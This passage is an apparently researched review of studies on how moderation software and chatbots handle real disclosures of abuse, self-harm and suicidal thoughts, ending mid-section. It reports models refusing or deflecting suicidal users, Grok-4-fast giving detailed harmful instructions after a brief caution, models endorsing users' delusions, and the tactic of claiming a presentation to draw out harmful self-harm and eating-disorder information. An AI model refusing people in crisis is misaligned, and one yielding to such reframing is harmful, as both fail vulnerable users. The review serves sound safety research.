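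The researchers also tested a remedy by changing how the platform's guidelines were framed. People across the political spectrum became less likely to silence accounts of racism. This suggests that some users flag such posts partly because of how they understand the rules, not only out of hostility toward the people who write them.

A similar change might help with some moderation software. Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude, when a developer uses it as a moderator, both follow a written prompt, so developers could try wording that allows victims' accounts. This would not work for OpenAI's moderation model, which has fixed categories. When Kim and colleagues gave classifiers of that type another company's definitions, the classifiers did not apply them.

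### Why victims' accounts resemble abuse

Suppose a man posts that his neighbour shouted a racial slur at him and told him to move away. To report exactly what happened, he has to repeat those words. If the neighbour had posted the same insult, the two posts would share their most offensive words and differ mainly in the surrounding text, such as "he called me" or "I've told the police".

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful. If a word appears mostly in the harmful examples, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of harm, and a few words that mark a quotation may not be enough to lower the score. *Language and context in cyberbullying research*, a review of work from 2010 to 2025, warns that false positives can suppress quotation, activists' replies to abuse, and reclaimed slurs.

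Single words can have this effect even when nobody is quoting anything. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) reports that software often wrongly flags sentences such as "I'm gay" because words for identities so often appear in hostile comments online. Its audit of five moderation systems included a set of short phrases that differed only in the identity named. OpenAI's model wrongly flagged phrases naming gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people at 3.59 times its overall rate for that set, and wrongly flagged none of the phrases about race, sex or disability.

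OpenAI had trained the model with such phrases, which probably explains the zeros. So a company can remove the effect for particular words if it looks for them, though the training evidently didn't work for every group. Training on short phrases may also do little for longer texts. Across all their data, Proebsting and colleagues found that software was more likely to flag text for self-harm if it was about disability. A disabled person who mentions their condition while describing mistreatment might therefore trigger a self-harm flag without mentioning self-harm.

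If shared vocabulary is the cause, fiction should be flagged too, and the violence flags on television scripts fit this prediction. True accounts may still score higher, because a novelist can leave the worst of a scene to the reader's imagination, while a woman preparing a statement for the police can't leave out what her attacker said or did. The details that make her account credible are also the ones most likely to raise its score.

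Vocabulary is a less convincing explanation for the human users in Lee and colleagues' study, who could presumably tell a quotation from an insult. Some may have disliked seeing a neighbour accused, or felt that the subject didn't belong on a local forum. People with the same attitudes could pass them on to the software by labelling its training examples. Proebsting and colleagues mention human bias in those labels as another possible cause of wrongful flags. More varied vocabulary in the training data would not correct biased labels.

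### Why the flag rates cannot be set side by side

Anyone who wanted to prove that moderation favours fiction could find figures to support it in these audits, and so could anyone who wanted to prove the opposite. All the figures below are for moderation software from OpenAI:

| Audit | Texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Counselling transcripts | 2% |
| Mahomed and colleagues | Real television scripts | 69% |
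| Proebsting and colleagues | Acceptable online comments | About 20% |
| Proebsting and colleagues | Acceptable film and television summaries, with some of OpenAI's test data | About 3% |

The top two rows suggest that OpenAI's software flags fiction far more often than real conversations, but the bottom two suggest that it flags fiction far less often than real comments. Other systems that Proebsting and colleagues tested also flagged fiction less often. Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 20% of the comments and 6% of the fiction, and Claude, with Anthropic's moderation prompt, wrongly flagged about 60% and 8%.

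But the comments came from comment sections, Twitter and a white supremacist forum, and were not disclosures. The researchers read 50 that OpenAI's model had wrongly flagged and found that 42 concerned politics. Most of the fictional material consisted of summaries from Wikipedia and film databases, which rarely contain graphic language. Proebsting and colleagues suggest that this set may have been easier to moderate. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between political arguments and plot summaries more than the difference between truth and fiction.

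The top two rows also have problems. Mahomed and colleagues tested an older version of OpenAI's software on much more violent material. They also ran each real script 60 times, whereas Kim and colleagues ran each transcript five times and took the majority result. Length matters too, since Proebsting and colleagues found that almost every system was more likely to wrongly flag longer texts. Their figures count only flags on texts that people had judged acceptable, while the other two audits counted flags on every text.

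Even a score from a single system can be hard to interpret. Mahomed and colleagues used nearly 270,000 results to estimate the old OpenAI model's threshold for flagging text in each category. The thresholds were about 0.62 for violence, 0.38 for self-harm and 0.24 for sexual content involving minors, so a score of 0.5 would trigger a flag for self-harm but not for violence. Because OpenAI's scores are not on a common scale, the lower threshold does not prove that the company was stricter about self-harm than about violence.

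Results also depend on which company's software is tested. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems on 1.3 million computer-generated sentences. The French company Mistral's moderation model was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech, while OpenAI's was less consistent. If one researcher tested testimony with Mistral's software and another tested novels with OpenAI's, the choice of software alone could produce a gap between the two results.

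Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by using interchangeable phrases, as Proebsting and colleagues did. They could take accounts of sexual violence or domestic abuse, which none of these audits examined separately, and run each through the same version of the same classifier three times, worded as the writer's own experience, a friend's and a character's. OpenAI's moderation model is free, so the main obstacle would be finding survivors willing to let researchers use their words.

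## Experiments on how models answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Unlike a moderation classifier, which only labels a message, a chatbot has to answer it. When researchers give chatbots messages written by suicidal people, a few models, mostly small ones, refuse to engage with a noticeable share of the messages. A much wider range of models reply but miss signs of danger or give bad information. The experiments don't include fictional versions of the same messages, so they don't show whether models handle fiction better.

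Research on over-refusal began with ordinary requests. Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, as early evidence of the problem. Models have changed a great deal since then, and someone who writes that they want to die may not be requesting anything except a reply.

### Real posts and eight models

Goel and colleagues tested models on 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another. They also used 1,500 social media posts from a dataset on self-harm and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm.

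Eight models answered each post under four conditions: with a label describing what the post contained, with a protocol for how to respond, with both, and with neither. Clinicians helped develop the protocol. For the Reddit posts, the label came from a classifier for themes such as loneliness, self-hate and a reduced fear of death. For the other posts, the label was a statement that human annotators had found self-harm.

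OpenAI's GPT-5-nano then judged every reply. It was not shown which model had written the reply or under which condition. It first labeled each reply as a refusal or not, counting as refusals any replies that only gave a referral or offered generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. Separately, it checked each reply against the researchers' 29-item rubric and flagged those in which it found at least one problem.

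Even without the label or the protocol, the prompt described the model as "a helpful and empathetic assistant" and included an instruction to respond with kindness. It also presented the disclosure as a post to answer, not as the user's own message. The results may therefore differ from what happens when a suicidal person writes to a chatbot directly.

### Refusals and poor replies

These are the results for the Reddit posts:

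| Model | Refusals, no label or protocol | Flagged replies, no label or protocol | Flagged replies, label only | Flagged replies, protocol only | Flagged replies, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
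| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Across the three sets of posts, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4%, Llama-3.1-8B 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models refused at most 3% of any set. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small, but size can't fully explain their refusals, because MedGemma-1.5-4B is also small and hardly ever refused. The test did not include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

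Poor replies were far more common than refusals. MedGemma refused fewer than 1% of the Reddit posts, yet the judge flagged almost 64% of its replies. For most models the main problem was inattention, meaning that they missed signs of suicide risk, severe distress, abuse or danger to somebody else. For example, a reply would count as inattentive if it gave only sleep tips to a woman who had also mentioned that her husband hits her. The exception on the Reddit posts was Gemini-3.8-Flash, which gave inaccurate information more often than it missed such signs.

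The flag rates make the replies sound worse than many of them probably were, because a single problem is enough for a flag. A warm and attentive reply with an out-of-date phone number counts the same as one that ignores a suicide plan. But even for the best model, more than one in six replies to the Reddit posts were flagged.

Telling a model that a post concerned suicide did not reliably improve its replies. With the label alone, Llama-3.1-8B refused 1.2% of Reddit posts, down from 12.9%, but the share of its replies that were flagged rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also had significantly more flagged replies to those posts, and none had significantly fewer. Results for the other posts were mixed. The share of flagged replies fell from 45.8% to 26.1% for MedGemma on the self-harm dataset, but rose from 24.3% to 67.4% for Gemma-3-27B on the posts from X. Gemma-3-27B's replies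 were more attentive, but they often recommended irrelevant or unreliable sources of support or urged an inappropriate escalation.

The label's effect is hard to isolate because the labelled prompt also called the model "safety-aware" and asked it to be sensitive. Still, the results suggest that if a company uses a classifier to tell a chatbot when a user may be suicidal, the chatbot may replace a refusal with a bad answer unless it also gets guidance on what to do next.

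### Why a model might refuse a disclosure

Goel and colleagues also looked inside six of the models for a cause of the refusals. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took 255 harmful instructions and 255 harmless ones, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

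d = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, d, is a direction that runs from activations typical of harmless requests towards those typical of harmful requests. Earlier research had found that directions like this control refusal in several models. The researchers could also score each prompt by its position along d and compare the score with what the model did.

The researchers then scored the suicidal posts in the same way. The posts that a model refused usually scored higher than the ones it engaged with, which would not be expected if the direction had nothing to do with disclosures. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen post that the model engaged with. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For explicit refusals, it was between 0.73 and 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and between 0.88 and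 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The pattern did not appear everywhere. For gpt-oss-20b on the self-harm dataset, the figure for refusals of any kind was 0.49, although the model refused only 20 of those posts. Several other models refused too few posts for a meaningful test.

To find out whether the direction helped to cause the refusals, the researchers removed it from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, they subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it and left the rest alone:

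h′ = h − (h · d̂)d̂

Here h is the original activations, h′ the altered ones, and d̂ the direction scaled to length one. Phi-4-mini's refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 87% to 2%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

The same change greatly reduced refusals of the suicidal posts. The researchers tested it on a smaller set that included every post the model had originally refused. Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals fell from 20–31% to less than 1%, although it still deferred or gave generic sympathy in some replies. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of every kind fell from 30–39% to less than 1%.

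This is strong evidence that, in these two models, disclosures can trigger a mechanism for blocking harmful requests. Goel and colleagues avoid claiming that the models mistake a disclosure for a harmful request. They did not test whether a story about suicide would also trigger the mechanism.

Removing the mechanism raised the share of flagged replies to the Reddit posts from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. A company that tried to fix refusals this way would get a model that engages more but gives worse replies, and that no longer refuses most harmful requests.

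### The clinicians' protocol

Under the protocol, the model assigns each post one of three levels of concern. At the standard level, it should offer empathy and practical help without bringing up suicide unnecessarily. At the elevated level, it should reflect back what the person said, ask about their safety, mention the 988 crisis line and encourage them to talk to a professional or someone they trust.

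The crisis level includes anyone who expresses a wish to die. Here the reply should be "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling". The model should say it is concerned, validate the person's distress in one or two sentences and give emergency and crisis numbers. It should urge them to contact someone who can be with them, and end by asking whether they are safe. The reply should be under about 150 words and contain no coping exercises or problem-solving.

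The protocol worked much better than the label. Alone, it significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Adding the label made the reduction significant in all 24, with between 1.9% and 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts still flagged. Refusals fell too. Phi-4-mini refused 10.7% of the Reddit posts with the protocol alone and 0.7% with both.

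One of the two exceptions suggests why the label sometimes helped. Gemini-3.8-Flash's replies to the posts from X were flagged about as often with the protocol alone (16.5%) as before (16.9%), but adding the label reduced the rate to 2.1%. The label put all of those posts at the elevated level. Without it, the model had to choose a level, and it probably judged many of the posts to be less serious than the annotators had.

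The protocol did more than suppress refusals. When the researchers shifted Phi-4-mini's activations back towards refusal while it followed the protocol, it refused 10.5% of Reddit posts, up from 1.7%, but the judge still flagged only 3.7% of its replies. The same shift did not bring refusals back in Llama-3.1-8B, so the link between the protocol and the refusal direction is less clear for that model.

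These results are impressive, but the protocol's crisis reply is itself close to a referral-only reply, differing only by a sentence or two of validation and a question at the end. The rubric has items for missed danger, wrong information and overconfidence, but none for cutting a conversation short, so the judge has little to flag in a brief script with the right phone number and no other advice.

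That can't explain all of the improvement. At the elevated level, the protocol allows a fuller reply with some practical suggestions, and the judge still flagged only 2.1% to 6.6% of replies to the self-harm dataset and the posts from X when the models had both the label and the protocol. The protocol therefore helps models avoid many recognisable mistakes, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an automated judge can't establish whether a suicidal person would find any of these replies supportive.

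### Open and hidden crises

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, including forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. The models received the messages without instructions. GPT-4o-mini then scored their replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and academics with lived experience of mental health problems.

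| Model | Harmful replies to suicidal ideation | Harmful replies to self-harm | Middling replies to suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 26.93% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 5.88% |
| Grok-4-fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.28% |

"Harmful" means a score of 1, and "middling" means an average score above 2.3 and up to 3.6. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, came within one point of human raters 84% of the time, while two humans rating the same replies came within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also rated its own replies, but it gave them the lowest average score of any model's, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them.

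GPT-4o-mini got middling scores largely because of a stock answer. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that it frequently told people in crisis some version of "I can't provide the help you need" and then suggested a mental health professional. Of the replies in these experiments, this is the clearest example of the kind people complain about.

Goel and colleagues recorded no explicit refusals from GPT-4o-mini, while Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that it often refused. The messages were different, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the studies, but the most likely explanation is that only Goel and colleagues asked for an empathetic reply. If so, a sentence or two of instruction was enough to prevent these refusals, and models probably refuse more often without such an instruction than Goel and colleagues' results suggest.

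Grok-4-fast had a more dangerous fault. Many of its harmful replies opened with a brief caution and then gave detailed instructions.

The five models handled open disclosures better than indirect ones. Some people in crisis ask for information without saying why, and the models tended to answer these questions factually without checking whether the person was at risk. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) likewise reports that eight widely used models had significant difficulty recognising implied suicidal thoughts.

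In this respect, people who disclose suicidal thoughts get a safer reply, because the disclosure gives the model a reason to be careful. But this also gives someone who wants dangerous information a reason to hide those thoughts. That motive is different from wanting to be heard, so making chatbots better listeners would not remove it.

Another experiment suggests that models can recognise someone's distress and still fail to direct them to help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of long conversations with people whose distress grew until they disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others. In one conversation of each pair, the person also had a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was conscious. The models recognised distress about equally often in both, but directed people with delusions to help up to 4.5 times less often.

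Models again differed widely. Fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed a delusion to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. Asking models to assess the person's distress before replying did not solve the problem, but asking them to look for a delusion and giving them guidance on how to respond helped. Goel and colleagues similarly found that a protocol helped more than a label.

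### Withholding only the dangerous part

OpenAI has changed how it trains its models, which should reduce unnecessary refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company used to train models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Slight changes of wording could therefore produce opposite answers. For example, the older model o3 gave full technical details in answer to a question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

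The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completion, judges the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of only 0.1, so its reward is 0.1. A reply that leaves out the dangerous detail but helps with everything else might be just as safe and have a helpfulness score of 0.7, so its reward is 0.7. A very helpful reply that contains a seriously dangerous detail has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0. A reply can also earn helpfulness credit for supporting the user's wellbeing or suggesting a safe alternative, even if it doesn't do what the user asked.

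Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and asked reviewers to compare their replies to prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, and o3 gave similar results.

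The researchers' wider tests covered illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not disclosures of self-harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano, which belongs to the generation that introduced safe completion, gave warmer and more detailed replies than GPT-4o-mini and was more specific about where to find help. This is consistent with an improvement in how models answer disclosures of self-harm, but the two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may not be the reason.

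In principle, judging the reply should also narrow the gap in treatment between disclosure and fiction. A dangerous detail is equally dangerous in a story about Anna and in a reply to the user, and a sympathetic answer is safe in both. But Yuan and colleagues describe an exception in OpenAI's policy on illegal activity. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should politely disengage, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information requested.

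Withholding answers makes sense when someone threatens to blow up a building. If a company applied the same rule to self-harm, a person who admitted wanting to hurt themselves would be refused answers that a novelist would still get. OpenAI's Model Spec instead asks models to stay supportive when users disclose suicidal thoughts.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to improve refusals by steering a model while it runs, so that it still refuses what it should but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

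### Tests of finished products

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests of a finished product with more than 4,000 prompts. About half were run before OpenAI launched its new teenage mode in August 2026, and half after. Testers used accounts registered mainly to 13- and 17-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

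After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists considered necessary. Its replies were also about half as long as before, which Common Sense Media regards as mostly an improvement because shorter replies are easier to read in a crisis. These results provide little evidence about refusal, but they don't suggest that ChatGPT sends every distressed teenager straight to a hotline, since it gave too little direction towards help for many of the prompts.

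The testers also checked whether ChatGPT would alert parents. They linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's and had conversations of a few minutes to an hour on them. All the conversations included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in total. On one of these accounts, the alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

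OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it added this requirement to its help pages. Common Sense Media then found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. The three-hour requirement explains some of the missing alerts but not all of them. The theory about account history is also uncertain, because only two accounts produced any alerts.

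A missing alert is not always worse for the teenager, since one of the testers' invented users lived with an abusive father.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published before the tests finished, argues that excluding teenagers until adulthood would leave them unprepared to use an important technology, but accepts that they need special protections. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new mode doesn't behave very differently from the old one. The tests can't fully separate the teenage mode's effect from the effects of other changes to ChatGPT that summer.

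Large chatbots other than ChatGPT also miss signs of distress. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford researchers to test ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. A teenager who describes her symptoms without saying that she wants to die may therefore get a friendly reply that misses how ill she is.

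## Experiments that change the stated purpose or speaker

The reason a user gives for asking a dangerous question can change the answer. In one experiment, most of the models gave more harmful information about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders when the user claimed to need it for a presentation. The answer may also depend on whom the question is about. Six general-purpose models gave practical advice less often to a user with suicidal thoughts than to one asking about "someone" who had them. But no published experiment appears to have compared a true account with a fictional version of it and measured how well the model supported the user.

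### A claimed presentation

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes an early test of this kind. Researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. If ChatGPT refused, they tried giving a different reason for the request. They also sent each of their 60 prompts 20 times to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and labelled the replies by hand. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, meaning the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

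Reframing requests has weakened the safeguards of several chatbots in tests like the Center's, and fiction also comes up in lawsuits over users' deaths. But the Center's test can't show how much difference the stated reason made, because the researchers changed it only after a refusal, so the number of harmful answers could only go up.

The Center then compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the researchers gave each model 120 prompts and judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies and 63 of GPT-5's harmful. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), the Center concluded that safe completion was less effective than the old system of refusals. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a gap of 11 replies could be chance (p ≈ 0.15 if the replies are independent)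 and the two models differ in more than their safety training. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model by the time the Center published its results, and says the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

Calling a request fiction did not always get the older model to comply. Futurism reported that GPT-4o refused to write a fictional piece about suicide that GPT-5 agreed to write. But the report compares two models, not fictional and non-fictional versions of the same request.

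In *Beyond Simulations*, which first appeared in January 2026 and which they later revised, Stamatis and colleagues isolated the stated reason more carefully. They took 30 of the Center's prompts, ten on each subject, and sent each one 100 times to seven models, with and without a statement that the request was for a presentation. A language model judged the replies. These are the shares it labelled harmful:

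| Model | Suicide and self-harm, no reason | Suicide and self-harm, presentation | Eating disorders, no reason | Eating disorders, presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% | 54% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 35.1% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 40.1% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 38.1% | 90.7% |
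| Ash | 0.4% | 10% | 8.4% | 18% |

The statement affected some models much more than others. Kimi K2 gave harmful replies about suicide and self-harm more than four times as often, while GPT-5.2 gave them slightly less often. On drugs and alcohol, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies rose from 4.1% to 43%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 45% to 43% and Ash's from 9.9% to 8.8%.

Small differences in the table mean little because each percentage comes from about 1,000 replies to only ten prompts. If adding the statement changed a model's replies to one prompt from all refusals to all harmful answers, its rate would rise by ten points, as much as GPT-5.1's did on suicide and self-harm. GPT-5's rise from 12% to 13% could come from rounding, since all the GPT figures are whole numbers. Kimi K2's rise is harder to dismiss because it must involve at least five of the ten prompts.

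It is also unclear when the models received the statement. Stamatis and colleagues say in one place that they sent it as a second message, after the model's first reply, and in another that they added it to the original prompt. If they sent it second, asking twice may have caused some of the extra harmful replies.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot and one of the seven products tested. A fifth has had research funding from the company. Ash had the lowest rates in the table, but the statement raised its rate of harmful replies on suicide and self-harm from 4 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, about the same rate as Gemini 3 Flash. The team tested all the models without the system prompts, banners and classifiers that finished products have.

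### What a count of harmful replies leaves out

These tests measure whether a model releases dangerous information, not whether it treats people well. A chatbot that answered every message with a helpline number or an insult would therefore get a perfect score.

Ash's results on another test show why a low rate of harmful replies can be hard to interpret. Stamatis and colleagues asked the same models 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had already rated by risk, and recorded how often each model answered directly by supplying the information requested. On the four safest questions, which asked for things like national statistics, the three GPT models answered directly every time and Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's result could reflect either careful judgment or indiscriminate avoidance. If it is avoidance, Ash's low rate of harmful replies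 comes partly from not answering questions.

Asking for help with a presentation also differs from asking for help with fiction, because someone preparing a talk wants facts, while a novelist may need only a convincing scene. Most of the prompts in *Fake Friend* ask for information without describing the user's state of mind. If the 30 prompts in the later test are similar, that test compares a user who claims to be preparing a presentation with one who gives no reason, rather than with one who has disclosed a wish to die.

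A model might be right to give a presenter a fuller answer than it gives a suicidal person. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rated the same replies with and without knowing the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the evaluators knew those circumstances. Giving both people the same answer might therefore endanger the suicidal person.

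The researchers then added personal context to the prompts, either details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither kind fully eliminated the difference between the two sets of ratings. So telling a chatbot more about themselves did not reliably get users a reply that was safe for them.

In the presentation test, Stamatis and colleagues also counted replies that encouraged the user to continue the conversation. For GPT-5, these rose from 20% to 88% on suicide and self-harm when the user mentioned a presentation. The Center treats such invitations as a fault, which is reasonable when the subject is how to hurt oneself. A study of support would have to score them the opposite way, because an invitation to say more might be the most valuable part of a reply to the woman whose uncle abused her.

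### From "I" to "someone"

Three of the 30 questions about suicide come close to a comparison of speakers. In one, the user has suicidal thoughts and wants advice. Another asks what to recommend to someone with such thoughts, and the third asks how to help a friend who may be suicidal. None of them asks for anything dangerous. The models gave direct answers this often:

| Model | User's own thoughts | "Someone" | A friend |
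|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 81% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 66% | 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| Ash | 93% | 90% | 85% |

All six general-purpose models answered directly less often when the question was about the user than when it was about "someone". The gap was larger than chance would normally produce in 100 runs for the GPT models and Kimi K2, but not for DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 3 Flash. Ash, which was trained on psychotherapy data, showed no such drop.

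This result comes closest to showing that people get less help when they speak for themselves, but it is weak evidence. There was only one question of each kind, and the wording differed slightly in other ways. The friend question also makes a different request, because it asks what a bystander should do. Most importantly, a less direct answer is not necessarily worse. It might address the person's safety or feelings before offering advice, as a good listener might, or it might give only a helpline number, and the results don't distinguish between these.

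Other experiments suggest that models can become more cautious when users say more about themselves. Yildirim found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 38% of harmless tasks when the user gave an ordinary biography and 46% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 28% to 32%, and the other six models' rates changed by less than three percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for testing several models. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness instead did not consistently have the same effect, so models may react to mental health in particular.

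Models can give less help to people who are candid, even when stigma is an unlikely explanation. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports a test in which researchers rewrote requests for help with misconduct and sent both versions to eight models. Stating the requester's motivation raised refusals from 55% to 63%, and stating which facts the requester wanted to conceal raised them from 49% to 65%. The extra refusals were desirable here, but the same caution would be harmful if it carried over to people who explain why they need support.

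Models can also refuse to process true accounts when the user has a good reason for asking. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused to process parts of the interviews, most often citing descriptions that were too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also led to refusals, and one racial slur almost guaranteed them. Some refusals mentioned a rule against glorifying violence, although the survivors were describing what had happened to them.

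In that study, a researcher made the request, not a survivor, so the refusals can't have been a reaction to the user's own disclosure. They are consistent with models reacting to the words in an account, regardless of who sends it. But the study didn't include invented interviews containing the same words, so we can't tell whether the models would have refused fiction less often.

### The missing experiment

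A useful experiment would start with real accounts of suicidal thoughts, self-harm and past abuse, from people who had agreed to their use in research. Each account would end with the same harmless request, such as whether the person's feelings make sense, and researchers would write it in four versions:

| | Told as "I" | Told as "she" or "he" |
|---|---|---|
| **True account** | The user's own experience | A friend's experience |
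| **Story** | A first-person narrator's experience | A character's experience |

The first-person narrator is important because the usual comparison between a user and a character both replaces "I" with "she" and presents the events as invented. Researchers could separate these effects by testing all four versions. Each version would need an introductory sentence of similar length, since Yildirim found that even an ordinary biography can change a model's behaviour.

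Requests for dangerous information, which a model may be right to refuse, would belong in a separate test with only the totals published.

#### What to measure

Researchers would score refusal, referral and support separately. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that models nearly always encouraged people in distress to seek some kind of help but pointed to a specific resource only 41% of the time, so a yes-or-no score for referral would not be enough. Researchers should also record whether the referral is specific and whether it accompanies a real answer or replaces one.

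People at risk may also value referrals less than others expect. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six chatbot replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Their favourite acknowledged the user and then showed crisis resources. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered resources or a handover to a human 1.30 places higher, on average, than replies that kept the conversation going. Among those with two or more markers of risk, the difference was 0.07. A study that rewarded every referral would therefore reflect the preferences of people at low risk better than those of people at high risk.

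Measuring how supportive a reply is would need human raters, including clinicians and people who have been suicidal or survived abuse. They should judge whether the reply responds to what the person wrote, whether it is accurate, and whether it sounds judgmental. Tone matters even in a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that refusals about suicide and self-harm were more caring than refusals on other subjects, but about 40% of them still expressed a negative attitude.

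The raters should score each reply twice, first without knowing the framing and then with the original message visible. The first score shows whether the replies differ in quality, and the second shows whether the difference suits the person. Researchers would have to remove names and pronouns for the first round, because a reply about "Anna" would reveal the framing.

The second score is harder to assign for fiction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes one user who expressed distress indirectly through a role-play scene before disclosing it. A good reply to a story might therefore leave room for the writer to talk about themselves without assuming that they are the character. Before seeing any results, raters would need to agree on how much credit to give for this.

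#### How many accounts

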